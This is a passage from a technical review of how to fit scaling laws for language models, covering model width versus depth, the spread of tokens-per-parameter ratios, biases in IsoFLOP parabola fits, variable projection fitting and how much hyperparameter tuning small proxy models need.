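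Differences in shape cannot explain the large changes from row to row, because the rows contain almost the same shapes. The jump to 0.799 probably comes from the cut-off. At 120 billion tokens, a 50-million-parameter model has trained on 2,400 tokens per parameter and a 2-billion-parameter model on 60, so every run in this subset is far above the Chinchilla ratio of about 20. The best model for any budget is then the largest one that can be trained on 120 billion tokens. Its size is nearly proportional to compute, which pushes the exponent towards 1.

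The full data may have the opposite problem. The highest compute budget was enough to train a model of about 6 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, but the largest model available had 2 billion. At high budgets, the best model in the data is therefore too small, which flattens the fitted line.

The halved-rate and cooldown runs stopped near 100 billion tokens, so they should be compared with the fit to the first 100 billion. Halving the learning rate moved the Approach 1 exponent by only 0.014. Cooldown moved it by 0.098, but some of that change may come from sparser sampling, because the cooled models provide data only every 10 billion tokens. Approach 3 hardly changed after cooldown.

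To test the influence of individual shapes, McLeish and colleagues left out one model shape at a time and refitted both laws. The recommended number of tokens per parameter varied little compared with the gap between the Kaplan and Chinchilla rules. Approach 1 was steadier in this test, although it was less steady in the table. The test would not detect a bias that all the models share, or one that grows gradually with size.

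They also picked five Gemstones models that resembled Chinchilla models in size and aspect ratio, and matched their token counts. With Approach 3, the Gemstones exponent fell from 0.697 to 0.632, and the Chinchilla exponent rose from 0.513 to 0.612 when the fit used only the matching Chinchilla runs. The Chinchilla models vary little in shape, so the choice of runs alone can move an exponent by about 0.1. Matching the runs also removed most of the gap between the two exponents, although five models is a very small sample.

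Forecasts of loss were much more reliable than the exponents. A fit to the models below 1.8 billion parameters predicted the late-training losses of the larger models with an average error of 0.63%, about the same as a fit that included them.

### Deep models save compute, wide models save time

For a given number of FLOPs, the deeper Gemstones models generally reached a lower loss, and the ranking was the same on four collections of web text. The deeper models also generally had higher average accuracy on benchmarks such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. For example, among the three models with about 1 billion parameters, accuracy increased with depth at roughly equal compute.

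The wider models did better when training was measured in GPU-hours. A transformer must finish one layer before starting the next, so a deep, narrow model performs a long series of small operations. The Gemstones team used tensor parallelism, which splits the matrices inside each layer across several GPUs. With this method, a wide, shallow model gives each GPU more work between exchanges of data and needs fewer exchanges.

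McLeish and colleagues caution that the advantage of wide models is probably due to how the team trained them. They did not use pipeline parallelism, which places different layers on different GPUs and can make deep models faster. Developers with other hardware can run each shape for a few steps, record the time per step and refit the published data in their own GPU-hours.

The least efficient models, which were narrow and deep, needed about 50% more FLOPs and over 200% more GPU-hours than the best models to reach the same loss.

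### Whether the deep models had a fair chance

Comparing shapes is only fair if each model has a suitable learning rate. The Gemstones team divided a base rate by the width and by the square root of the depth, and chose the base from 1,000-step runs on four extreme shapes. Some of the widest models later became unstable. The team restarted them with more cautious settings, but most of them still diverged after 350 billion tokens. The results are therefore least certain for the most unusual shapes.

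Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Don't be lazy* that earlier studies put deep models at a disadvantage. They tested this by comparing two sets of scaling rules. CompleteP is meant to keep the best learning rate the same as models become wider and deeper, while μP (maximal update parametrization) corrects only for width. They trained 7 to 10 shapes at each of three sizes (50 million, 300 million and 1.5 billion non-embedding parameters), using 20 tokens per parameter.

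At the largest size, the best model had a width of 1,984 and 32 layers, and the deepest had a width of 832 and 179 layers. The deepest model's loss was higher than the best model's by 0.084 under μP and by 0.044 under CompleteP, so poor tuning accounted for nearly half of the apparent harm from extreme depth under μP. CompleteP also widened the range of good shapes. With it, a model with an aspect ratio of 11.8 came within 1% of the best loss, whereas under μP the ratio had to be at least 38.7.

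Better tuning did not change the best aspect ratio, which was about 32 for the smallest size, 43 for the middle one and 62 for the largest, all well below the usual 100. Dey and colleagues also describe Gemstones as finding shallow models optimal, but in the published Gemstones results, deep models did better per FLOP and wide models did better only per GPU-hour.

Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, argue the opposite, that most large models are far too deep. They trained 30 models with up to about 7 billion parameters. At the largest size, a model with 32 layers reached a loss of 2.298 and one with 64 layers reached 2.417. But every model used the same peak learning rate and random seed, so the gap may reflect poor tuning of the deeper model. The deeper model also had 7% fewer parameters and used 10% less compute.

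Fahim and Karim recommend that depth grow as C^0.12 and width as C^0.34, but they derived these exponents by setting their penalty for excess depth to zero and using constants from the Kaplan study. Without the penalty, their formula depends only on depth × width², so it cannot determine a best depth. Their data are more useful for showing that moderate changes in shape have little effect on loss. Among their models with about 1.1 billion parameters, aspect ratios of 27, 75 and 213 gave losses within 1% of one another.

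### Scaling laws with separate terms for width and depth

Instead of holding shape constant, researchers can put it into the formula. Liu and colleagues replaced the model-size term with one term for width and another for depth:

L = E + a/width^p + b/depth^q + B/D^β

They fitted this to 203 data points from the Chinchilla study, after removing the 40 with the highest losses, most of which came from early in training. The exponent was 0.98 ± 0.08 for width and 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth. The average error was 0.4% on both the fitted data and held-out random fifths. The depth exponent is less certain partly because width and depth rise together in the Chinchilla family, which makes their effects hard to tell apart.

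An exponent near 1 means that doubling the depth halves the depth term. Liu and colleagues propose that most middle layers make similar small corrections to the same estimate. If the layers' errors are independent, averaging over the layers leaves an error proportional to one over the square root of the depth. Near its minimum, the loss rises with the square of that error, so the depth term is proportional to one over the depth. In the public Pythia models, they found that each middle layer made a smaller change in deeper models and that successive changes were nearly unrelated, as this explanation predicts.

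If both exponents are exactly 1, the best shape follows from minimizing a/width + b/depth while keeping depth × width² fixed. The minimum lies where

a/width = 2b/depth, so width/depth = a/(2b)

The best aspect ratio is then the same at every size, and both terms fall as N^(-1/3), an exponent close to the 0.34 in the Chinchilla study. Doubling the aspect ratio from its best value would raise the sum of the two terms by about 6%, and quadrupling it by 26%. This is consistent with the experiments, in which moderate changes of shape do little damage and extreme ones do much more.

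It also shows how a family's shape rule affects an ordinary fit that uses only N:

| How the family grows | Width term falls as | Depth term falls as |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed aspect ratio | N^-0.33 | N^-0.33 |
| Depth as width^0.67, like Chinchilla | N^-0.37 | N^-0.25 |
| Fixed depth | N^-0.50 | does not fall |

In a family with fixed depth, such as the 32-layer models in one comparison of optimizers, the depth term is constant, so a fit of the ordinary formula includes it in the irreducible loss E. A deeper target model could then reach a lower loss than the forecast.

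Direct searches for the best shape disagree with the constant ratio, and with one another. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, trained 254 models in 152 shapes at twelve sizes from 0.3 million to 50 million parameters. The models read text one byte at a time, so they had a vocabulary of only 256 entries and very small embeddings. The best depth rose from 6 layers at the smallest size to 20 at 10 million parameters and 40 at 50 million. A fit to all the shapes gave

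best depth ≈ 5.3 × (N / 1 million)^0.46

with width growing as N^0.27. By this rule, models should become relatively deeper as they grow, while Dey and colleagues found that they should become relatively wider. Extended to 1.5 billion parameters, the rule calls for about 150 layers, nearly five times the 32 that worked best in the CompleteP experiments. The two studies already differ at 50 million parameters, where one found 40 layers best and the other 16.

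Sun and colleagues do not claim that their rule applies to large models. They matched the parameter counts of different shapes but not their compute, and they did not tune separately for each depth. Including shape did reduce the typical error in predicted loss for model sizes left out of the fit, from 0.084 to 0.070. A formula with separate width and depth terms had nearly the same error, 0.072, and was better at picking a good shape for a given size.

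### Practical choices

**Holding the aspect ratio fixed** needs the fewest runs and suits all three Chinchilla approaches. The developer should use the target model's ratio, since the fit gives no information about others. Small models can match a ratio only roughly, because layers come in whole numbers and widths usually have to be multiples of the attention head size. At a ratio of about 100, a 50-million-parameter proxy would have only about 7 layers, compared with 16 in the best model of that size in the CompleteP experiments. If small models do perform better at lower ratios, the smallest proxies will have higher losses than they would at their best ratios, and the forecast will be too optimistic.

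A developer who already has a rule for how depth grows with width can use it to set the shape of every proxy as well as the target. This takes no more runs than keeping the ratio of width to depth fixed. However, the learning rates must remain suitable as depth changes, or the fit will mix tuning errors with the effect of size. The resulting law applies only to models built by that rule, so making the target shallower later would require new proxies.

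**Varying the shape deliberately** is the only option that shows whether the target's shape is a good one, but it takes the most compute. Training three shapes at every size roughly triples the number of runs. Gemstones used about 40,000 node-hours, including its additional experiments, where a node is a server with several GPUs. Models of many shapes also fit poorly into IsoFLOP curves, so Gemstones skipped Approach 2.

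A developer can use less compute by keeping one shape rule for the main series and testing a deeper and a wider model at two of its sizes. If the same shape wins at both sizes by a similar margin, the main series is probably safe to extrapolate. If the winner changes, the developer needs a third size to see which way the best ratio of width to depth is moving. The developer should also record the time per step in each run, since the shape with the lowest loss for a given number of FLOPs may take longer to train.

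## Choosing model sizes, token counts and a fitting method

After setting a rule for the shape of the proxies, a developer must choose a parameter count and a token count for each one. These choices limit what the fit can recover. A common approach is to train every proxy on the same number of tokens per parameter, often 20. These runs can be used to forecast the loss of a larger model trained at that ratio, but they provide very little information about whether the ratio is a good one.

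### Why one tokens-per-parameter ratio is not enough

If every run has D = kN, the loss formula becomes

L = E + A/N^α + (B/k^β)/N^β

When α and β are equal, the two penalties merge into one:

L = E + ψ/N^α, where ψ = A + B/k^α

The runs determine ψ, but every pair of A and B that gives the same ψ fits them equally well. For example, these three laws all have α = β = 0.35 and predict identical losses for any model trained on 20 tokens per parameter:

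| A | B | Loss above E, 1 billion parameters, 20 tokens each | Loss above E, 1 billion parameters, 200 tokens each | Compute-optimal tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1,997 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 225 |
| 500 | 1,427 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 20 |
| 700 | 856 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 1.8 |

A developer whose runs all used 20 tokens per parameter would have no basis for choosing between these laws, even though their recommended ratios differ by a factor of more than 100.

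Fitted exponents usually differ a little, so the two penalties shrink at slightly different rates as N grows. This difference is the only way to separate them in the fit. With the 2022 Chinchilla exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, the ratio between the penalties changes by only 32% when N grows a hundredfold, and a little noise in the losses can hide a change that small.

Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, measured the problem with a condition number, which compares how tightly the data constrain the best-determined and worst-determined combinations of A and B. At a condition number of 10,000, the worst combination is 100 times as uncertain as the best. They proved that for runs at a single tokens-per-parameter ratio, the condition number grows as 1/ε², where ε is the gap between α and β. The Chinchilla gap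 of 0.06 gives 1/ε² = 278. For the 14 model sizes in their own experiments, the condition number itself was between 1,000 and 10,000. The 2024 refit of the Chinchilla data gives a gap of only 0.018, which makes 1/ε² about 11 times larger.

They then trained models with 5 million to 77 million parameters on five text collections, using two layouts with similar numbers of runs. One layout used 12 ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter. The other combined ten model sizes with 12 dataset sizes from 10 million to 276 million tokens, giving ratios from roughly 0.2 to 55. They fitted four scaling formulas to each layout and tested the fits on larger models and larger datasets.

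The varied layout predicted the held-out losses better in 1,460 of 1,500 comparisons (97.3%). Its typical error was 0.156, against 0.237 for the narrow layout. The narrow layout's fit matched its own training runs more closely, so a developer looking only at the quality of the fit would have chosen the narrow layout. On Wikipedia text, the narrow layout implied that optimal model size grows as C^0.36, and the varied layout implied C^0.68. The second figure isn't reliable either, because that fit estimated the irreducible loss as zero.

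The 97.3% figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the 1,500 comparisons are 50 combinations of text, formula and training stage, each refitted from 30 random starts. The varied layout had the lower average error in 49 of the 50. But in a preliminary test with ratios of 10 to 15, which are closer to the ones developers use, it did better in only 19 of 30 comparisons, which could be chance. When Kricheli and colleagues drew equal-sized subsets from ten public sets of runs, the varied subsets did better about half the time. The algebra for a single ratio is secure, but it is much less certain how much a developer gains by going from several ratios to a full grid, especially for models above 1 billion parameters.

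Li and colleagues found a related effect in three sets of runs, two from earlier studies and one they trained themselves. The fitted optimal ratio of tokens to parameters at large budgets was below 18 when they kept only runs with a ratio of at most 18, and above 22 when they kept only runs with a ratio of at least 22. Leaving out the largest models also changed the optimum a lot.

### How far apart the ratios should be

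A developer can check a planned layout before training anything. Kricheli and colleagues compute k^(−β) for each ratio k, using a published value of β, and require that

variance of k^(−β) ≥ (1 + mean of k^(−2β))² / 100

The 100 is the highest condition number they accept. For ratios of 20 and 400 with β = 0.28, the two values of k^(−β) are 0.432 and 0.187. Their variance is 0.0151, which is above the threshold of 0.0123, so the layout passes. With ratios of 20 and 100, the variance is only about half the threshold, so that layout fails. But the test is approximate. For the ten model sizes that Kricheli and colleagues used for fitting, the exact condition number with ratios of 20 and 100 is 80, which is acceptable.

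Kricheli and colleagues applied the test to 24 published layouts, and 11 passed. The Chinchilla study, with ratios from 0.04 to 341, passed by a factor of more than five. The layout for OLMo, a family of open models, used ratios of 20, 40, 100 and 200 and reached about half the threshold. Most of the layouts that failed missed the target condition number by less than a factor of four. Kricheli and colleagues think fits from these layouts still have some use, but only weakly determine the split between N and D.

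One recommendation for a fixed number of runs is to use just two ratios of tokens to parameters, far apart, with half the runs at each. Including intermediate ratios would reduce the variance of the ratios across runs. But training a model on 400 tokens per parameter takes 20 times as much compute as training it on 20, and runs at only two ratios do little to reveal whether the loss formula is wrong in between. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) took nearly the opposite approach to save compute. Its 117 runs left out very high and very low ratios, as well as all models below 200 million parameters.

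### Why an IsoFLOP parabola misses the optimum

IsoFLOP experiments automatically vary the ratio of tokens to parameters. With compute fixed, a model four times larger trains on a quarter of the tokens, so its ratio is 16 times lower. The method's weak point is the parabola that Approach 2 fits to each curve. Czech and colleagues showed that the parabola gives the wrong optimum even when the losses contain no noise.

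The error comes from the shape of the curve. Let w be the natural logarithm of N/N_opt, the model size relative to the best one. Along a curve of fixed compute, the loss formula expands to

L = L_opt + S × [ (α+β)/2 × w² + (β²−α²)/6 × w³ + … ]

where S = αA/N_opt^α. A parabola can match the w² term but not the w³ term, which makes one side of the curve steeper than the other. The w³ term vanishes only if α = β. With the 2022 Chinchilla exponents, the loss rises faster on the side of the small models. The parabola has to be symmetric, so its lowest point, or vertex, shifts towards larger models and the method recommends too few tokens.

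Only S depends on the compute budget, and it multiplies the whole expression, which doesn't move the vertex. So if the grid of model sizes is equally wide at every budget, the fitted optimum is off by the same percentage at every budget. On logarithmic axes, this error shifts the line of optimal size against compute up or down without changing its slope, so the fitted exponent is right but the intercept is wrong.

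The error grows with the width of the grid, because the w³ term matters more far from the optimum. In simulations with the Chinchilla constants, the intercept error was 0.3% for model sizes from half to twice the optimum (a ±2× grid) and 4.1% for a ±16× grid. Because the intercept is a logarithm, the 4.1% error made the recommended token count 5.1% too low at every budget. With α three times β, the token error on the ±16× grid was 23%. Czech and colleagues found exponent ratios of two to three in some published studies.

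### Grids centred in the wrong place

These simulations centred each grid exactly on the true optimum, which a developer doesn't know in advance. Czech and colleagues therefore also simulated off-centre grids, using equal exponents to remove the first error. When the grid was centred on three times the optimal token count at every budget, again only the intercept was wrong. When the centre drifted from the optimum at the smallest budget to three times the optimum at the largest, the exponent was wrong too, so the error grew with extrapolation.

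Bad centring affects narrow grids most. A ±2× grid centred on three times the optimum runs from 1.5 to 6 times the optimum and never includes it, so the developer has to extrapolate to find the minimum. The grid's width is therefore a compromise between tolerating bad centring and limiting the error from fitting a parabola. Czech and colleagues consider ±4× to ±8× typical of real experiments. A ±4× grid centred on 20 tokens per parameter covers 1.25 to 320 tokens per parameter, and with exponents like Chinchilla's, the error from fitting a parabola should be only about 1%.

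Czech and colleagues saw signs of off-centre and drifting grids in the published curves for Chinchilla, Llama 3 and DeepSeek's models. They read the Llama 3 points off Meta's published graph and refitted them. Their Approach 2 fit reproduced Meta's exponent of 0.537 for the growth of training tokens. Extrapolated to the compute used for Llama 3 405B, it gave an optimal token count about 60% higher than an Approach 3 fit to the same points. They estimate that, if the Approach 3 fit is right, training with the Approach 2 allocation would waste 6.5% of the budget, or $1.4 million (90% interval $412,000 to $2.9 million). This estimate is based only on the difference between the two fits, as nobody has trained both models to compare them.

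Unequal exponents cannot explain the result. The Llama 3 exponents are nearly the same, and a simulation with those exponents and a drifting grid wasted only 0.2% of the budget. The problem lay mostly in the particular points that Meta had measured. Czech and colleagues cleaned the data in stages:

1. They removed duplicate and nearly duplicate model sizes, then dropped any budget with fewer than six points.
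2. They removed points that lay much further from the minimum on one side than on the other, along with isolated outliers.
3. They dropped budgets whose curve bent downwards, or bent upwards too weakly to distinguish from a straight line.
4. They again dropped any budget left with fewer than six points.

The second and third steps removed nearly all of the estimated waste for Llama 3, and the two methods then agreed closely. Cleaning helped less with the Chinchilla data, where the estimated waste at Chinchilla's own budget fell from 37.9% to 12.5%.

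### Variable projection

Approach 3 avoids fitting a parabola but requires a search over five constants. Besiroglu and colleagues had already shown that such a search can stop too early. In one example, Czech and colleagues found that the error of the fit was about 3.5 × 10^11 times more sensitive to changes in the steepest direction than in the flattest. The flattest directions were almost entirely changes in A and B. An optimizer can therefore find α and β but stop with A and B still wrong, because adjusting them further barely reduces the error.

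Their remedy, variable projection, relies on the fact that the formula is linear in E, A and B once α and β are fixed:

1. Choose trial values of α and β.
2. Compute N^(−α) and D^(−β) for every run.
3. Solve for the best E, A and B by ordinary linear regression, which needs no search, and record the remaining error.
4. Repeat over a grid of α and β, then refine the best pair with an optimizer.

The search now has two dimensions, and in the same example its condition number is about 11. A grid of 1,024 starting points also covers the space much more finely, with 32 values each of α and β instead of the four values per constant it allows in the five-dimensional search.

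Czech and colleagues compared the methods on 9,216 simulated noisy datasets with very unequal exponents and drifting grids. The worst error in the exponent for model size was 716% with Approach 2, 296% with Approach 3 from a single random start, 44% with Approach 3 set up as in the Chinchilla study, and 34% with variable projection. The last two had about the same typical errors, so variable projection mainly makes a good fit easier to obtain. The noise in this test was mostly larger than in real experiments. But in a gentler test with equal exponents, well-centred grids and realistic noise, the variance of Approach 2's exponent was still about eight times that of the other methods.

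All these simulations generated their losses from the same formula that Approach 3 and variable projection fit, but real losses may not follow it exactly. Approach 2 is still worth running as a cross-check because it makes weaker assumptions, needing only a smooth minimum at each budget.

Variable projection also cannot make up for a poor choice of runs. If all the runs have the same ratio of tokens to parameters and α is close to β, N^(−α) and D^(−β) are nearly proportional, and the regression in step 3 cannot separate A from B. The choice of runs can also matter more than the choice of method. On 217 Chinchilla runs below 10^21 FLOPs, variable projection gave an exponent of 0.567 and Approach 3 gave 0.557. The earlier refit, which used 240 points, gave 0.51.

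### How many models and which checkpoints

Choshen and colleagues studied how accurately a few smaller models can forecast the loss of the largest one in a family. They advise training at least five models. Larger models generally improve the forecast, but not reliably, because a single unlucky run can spoil the fit. For the GPT-3, Gopher and OPT families, the four smallest models were enough for an error below 10%. They prefer several models of different sizes to repeated runs of one size, and leave open how to space the sizes.

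The best error they typically obtained was 4%, and they note that repeating a run with a different random seed can change the loss by up to 3.5%. Assuming that the target model would do no better than the best small model gave an average error of 18%, so the fits were useful. Still, 4% is a large error for many decisions. At a loss of 2.13, as in the worked example at the start, it is 0.085, more than the effect of halving the training compute. The Gemstones forecasts were much more accurate, but over a much shorter extrapolation.

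Choshen and colleagues also suggest two shortcuts. A developer can train the target model for up to 30% of its run and extrapolate from there, or train one smaller model and borrow A and α from another family. The second shortcut predicted the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model to within 1% from a 1-billion-parameter one, but it was off by 37% for the largest OPT model when extrapolating from 8.7 billion parameters to 175 billion.

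Borrowing might work because families differ in fewer ways than five constants would allow. Three combinations of the constants accounted for 99.49% of the variation between families, with A closely tied to α and B to β. But the fitting could also produce this pattern. According to Kricheli and colleagues, a 2026 study of optimizers by Volkova and colleagues found these pairings in poorly determined fits and attributed them to the formula and to narrow ranges of N and D.

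The most disputed advice is to include checkpoints saved during training in the fit. Choshen and colleagues got better forecasts when they did, and Choshen points out in MIT EECS's *How to build AI scaling laws for efficient LLM training* that these checkpoints require no extra training. The team recommends discarding checkpoints from the first 10 billion tokens, where the loss is erratic. For the OPT and Pythia families, this cut errors from over 15% to between 4% and 10%.

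That cut-off suits large published models but not small proxies. A 100-million-parameter proxy at 20 tokens per parameter trains on only 2 billion tokens, so the rule would discard the whole run. Li and colleagues instead tried dropping the first 10%, 20% or 50% of each run. Using checkpoints sometimes made their fits more stable, but the benefit depended on their other choices.

Choshen and colleagues also assumed that the learning-rate schedule made a negligible difference, although Hoffmann and colleagues had found that it raises the loss of checkpoints from the middle of a run. *Small-Scale Experiments* avoids this problem by keeping the learning rate constant in one main run and branching off a short decay phase after each eighth of the run. Each model then provides losses at eight token counts, all measured after the learning rate has decayed, with much less compute than eight separate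 runs would need. The losses at the two smallest token counts fitted the scaling law poorly, and dropping them noticeably improved predictions on a validation set.

### Conflicting advice about fitting, and what studies leave out

Li and colleagues recommend fitting fewer constants at a time and give the IsoFLOP method as an example, while Czech and colleagues recommend replacing IsoFLOP. Both consider a search over five constants unstable, and variable projection reduces the search to two. Li and colleagues also warn against plain grid search. Variable projection uses a grid only to find a starting point. In noise-free tests, a grid without refinement was the least precise of the methods that search over two constants.

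The starting values of the search can change the fitted law. When Li and colleagues started from the published Chinchilla constants, the search returned nearly the same constants, but a search from 4,500 starting points found a better fit to the same data. A developer who starts from a published law may therefore appear to confirm it. Li and colleagues judged many of their own fits by how close they came to the Chinchilla law, but a closer match does not show that a fit is more accurate. On tuning, they advise against sweeping the learning rate separately for each run.

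Readers often cannot tell which of these choices a study made. Of the 51 papers in the survey by Li and colleagues:

| What the paper provides | Papers |
|---|---|
| A scaling law with fitted numbers | 45 |
| A description of the training set-up | 40 |
| Definitions of the variables in the formula | 36 |
| A description of the evaluation | 29 |
| A description of the curve fitting | 28 |
| Analysis code | 19 |
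| Loss values or model checkpoints | 17 |

Most of the 51 papers did not check their law in any meaningful way, and most of those that gave the number of data points used fewer than 50. Researchers refitting the Chinchilla and Llama 3 laws began by reading points off a graph because the data were missing.

Li and colleagues propose a four-part checklist for researchers to report: the formula and its assumptions; the number of models and their sizes, token counts and hyperparameters, including how parameters and compute were counted; the checkpoints and text used to measure the loss; and the fitting method, including its starting values, excluded points and checks.

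### Laying out a grid of runs

1. **Decide what the fit is for.** To forecast the loss at one fixed ratio, train at least five sizes at that ratio and fit L = E + ψ/N^α. To choose the ratio, or to forecast at a different one, vary N and D separately.
2. **Set the budgets and sizes.** One workable plan has five budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOPs, each about three times the last, with seven model sizes spread over a ±4× range at each. Centred on 20 tokens per parameter, the sizes run from about 23 million to 365 million parameters at the lowest budget and from 230 million to 3.7 billion at the highest. The 35 runs use about 10^21 FLOPs, and the highest budget accounts for 70% of that.
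3. **Start with the cheapest budget.** Find its minimum and use it to centre the next grid. Repeat at each budget so that the centres don't drift.
4. **Finish every run properly.** Give each one its own learning-rate decay, or branch several decays from one constant-rate run.
5. **Fit the results in two ways.** Use variable projection, or Approach 3 from many starting points, and compare the recommended sizes with those from Approach 2. If they disagree, look for lopsided or nearly flat IsoFLOP curves.
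6. **Refit without the smallest models, then without the most extreme ratios.** If the recommendation moves a lot, add runs before relying on it.
7. **Choose extra runs by what they would settle.** Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Fit Better*, automate this step. Their method keeps several plausible fits and picks the run expected to reduce the uncertainty about the target most for its cost. On 65 scaling laws with existing data, it often came close to the accuracy of the full set of runs with about 10% of the compute.
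8. **Record every run, including the ones left out of the fit.** Note N, D, the final loss and the rule for counting parameters, so that someone else can repeat the analysis.

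## Tuning the proxy models well enough

A good layout of sizes and token counts still gives a misleading fit if some runs fall further short of their best possible loss than others. Two proxies are enough to show the effect on the reducible loss, which is the part of the loss above the irreducible loss E. Suppose that a perfectly tuned proxy has a reducible loss of 1.00 with one unit of compute, and another has 0.50 with 100 units. A power law through these points has an exponent of 0.151 and forecasts a reducible loss of 0.125 for a target run with a million units. The forecast changes if one or both proxies end up 5% above their best reducible loss:

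| Case | Loss at 1 unit | Loss at 100 units | Exponent | Forecast at 1 million units | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both fully tuned | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.151 | 0.125 | none |
| Small run 5% worse | 1.05 | 0.500 | 0.161 | 0.113 | 9% too low |
| Large run 5% worse | 1.00 | 0.525 | 0.140 | 0.145 | 16% too high |
| Both 5% worse | 1.05 | 0.525 | 0.151 | 0.131 | 5% too high |

Under-tuning the small run makes the fitted law too steep, and under-tuning the large run makes it too flat. If both runs fall short by the same percentage, the exponent is right and only the level is wrong.

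The forecast equals the cube of the large run's loss divided by the square of the small run's loss. A 1% error in the large run's loss moves the forecast by about 3%, and a 1% error in the small run's loss moves it by about 2% in the opposite direction. Both effects grow with the length of the extrapolation, so for a nearer target of 10,000 units of compute they would be about 2% and 1%.

Errors of this size are easy to miss. If E is 1.69, the small run's total loss rises only from 2.69 to 2.74. Porian and colleagues saw a slightly larger difference from changing only the warmup length.

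### How many settings to try

A team from Meta and New York University measured how much tuning a fit needs. For *Small-Scale Experiments*, they trained models at seven sizes, doubling from about 4 million to 268 million parameters, on 32 tokens per parameter. At each size they used random search, which means drawing every setting at random from a fixed range. They searched over seven settings:

- peak learning rate, from 0.00001 to 0.1
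- batch size
- length of the warmup
- weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at each update
- β2 and a related optimizer setting, β1
- a constant in the model's encoding of word positions

They tried more than 800 configurations at each of the four smallest sizes, 128 at each of the next two and 64 at the largest. They fitted the scaling law to the models with 4 million to 34 million parameters, used those with 67 million and 134 million to choose between methods, and kept the 268-million-parameter models for a final test.

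The team then repeated the fit as if they had tried fewer configurations. With 4 configurations per model size, they could see no scaling law. With 16, the losses were still too noisy for a reliable estimate. A law was clearly visible with 64, but its forecasts were weak, and it became accurate only with 256. With the full search, the typical forecast error for the 268-million-parameter models was about 0.0045 bits per character, which is loss measured with base-2 logarithms and averaged over characters instead of tokens.

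The figure of 256 trials applies to random search over very wide ranges. The learning rates alone span a factor of 10,000, so many of the sampled settings had no chance of working well. A developer who begins with sensible defaults should need fewer trials, though the experiment does not show how many fewer.

Other improvements mattered less for whether a law appeared, but some made it much more precise. The simplest fit used losses from several points in the best training run at each size. Choosing the best configuration separately for each combination of size and token count halved the mean squared error on the 268-million-parameter models. Learning-rate decay cut it by 98%, which makes the typical error about seven times smaller. Porian and colleagues had found that decay hardly changed the exponent for optimal model size, but a choice that barely changes that exponent can still affect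 how well a law forecasts loss. Forcing the exponents for parameters and data to be equal gave slightly better forecasts at the largest size and worse ones at the two sizes below it.

The team also tried six ways of counting parameters, which differed in whether they included the embedding, the output layer and the compute used for attention. All six gave a reasonable law. This is surprising, because the output layer makes up 93% of the smallest model by the team's preferred count, and the model's two transformer layers hold only about 100,000 parameters. However, the team judged each law by how well it forecast the loss of models up to eight times larger than those in the fit. The count still matters for splitting compute between parameters and tokens, as the Kaplan study showed.

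### Why small models are harder to tune

The explanation in *Small-Scale Experiments* relies on a theory of random search from *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (Lourie, He and Cho, 2025). Near the best settings, the loss rises roughly with the square of the distance from them. It rises noticeably in only a few directions, and the number of these directions is the effective number of hyperparameters, γ. This number can be much smaller than the number of hyperparameters in the search. For example, if a higher learning rate can make up for a larger batch, increasing both together may leave the loss almost unchanged.

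Suppose that γ is 1 and a developer wants to get four times closer to the best loss. A trial must then land twice as close to the best setting, which is half as likely. If γ is 2, the trial must land twice as close in two directions, which is a quarter as likely. In general, the share of random trials within a small distance ε of the best loss is proportional to ε^(γ/2). The best of M trials usually lies about where that share equals 1/M, so

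expected shortfall ∝ M^(−2/γ)

Doubling the number of trials cuts the shortfall to a quarter of its previous size when γ is 1, to half when γ is 2 and to about 0.63 when γ is 3. If 100 trials are enough at γ = 2, reaching the same shortfall takes about 14 trials at γ = 1 and about 860 at γ = 3. This assumes the same spread of losses in each case and no random variation between runs.

Lourie and colleagues tested the theory on 1,024 configurations of a 33-million-parameter language model. The theory matched the distribution of losses among the best 44%, so the simple region around the optimum can be large. They also retrained an image classifier 128 times at each of several settings. Except at the worst settings, the results followed a normal distribution, and its spread became constant as the settings improved.

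In the newer experiments, γ fell as models grew, reaching 1 at the larger sizes, and changed little with more training data. But the team did not let the fit return values below 1, so an estimate of exactly 1 may only mean that the fit reached this limit.

A more direct measure is the share of configurations whose loss is within 0.1 bits per character of the best, which rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. That threshold is loose, because at roughly four characters per token it equals about 0.28 in the per-token loss used in earlier examples, far more than the effect of halving the training compute.

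Combining these shares with the formula gives a rough idea of how far the best of M trials would fall short. The calculation takes γ as 2 for the small model and 1 for the large one, and ignores random variation between runs:

| Configurations tried | Typical shortfall at 4 million parameters | Typical shortfall at 134 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | over 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
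| 64 | 0.014 | under 0.001 |
| 256 | 0.003 | under 0.001 |

These estimates, in bits per character, agree well with the results of the search. With 16 trials per size, the small model is much further from its best loss than the large one is, which makes a fitted scaling law too steep. With 256 trials, the small model's shortfall is smaller than the typical forecast error of the full fit.

Sensitivity fell most when parameters and data grew together. The team measured the gap between the best loss and the loss that a quarter of configurations reached. Training a small model on more text or enlarging a briefly trained model hardly narrowed this gap. It closed when either the parameter count or the amount of data was already large and the other increased. The share of good configurations also rose with size when the team chose the depth and number of attention heads at random, so the pattern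 does not depend on one set of model shapes.

The team tried fitting a single formula to the losses of all configurations at all sizes, which could save runs by letting a developer read off the best settings. Of the several formulas they tried, the most accurate let the best settings change with scale. Its mean squared error on the largest models was 0.0066, a third of the error from ignoring the settings, but still a typical error of 0.08 bits per character. The ranking of the formulas also depended on details of how the team fitted them, so they went back to tuning each size separately.

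### Dividing a tuning budget across sizes

Thorough tuning is practical because small runs use little compute. If training tokens grow in proportion to parameters, compute grows with the square of model size. One run with 1 billion parameters then uses as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million, 1,024 with 34 million or 65,536 with 4 million. Trying 256 configurations at each of the four smallest sizes (4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters) takes about a third of the compute of one 1-billion-parameter run.

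An appendix to *Small-Scale Experiments* derives how many runs each size should get. It starts with the weight of each size in the forecast. If the developer knows E, the reducible losses lie on a straight line on logarithmic axes, and ordinary regression gives size j the weight

h_j = 1/K + (u* − ū)(u_j − ū)/S

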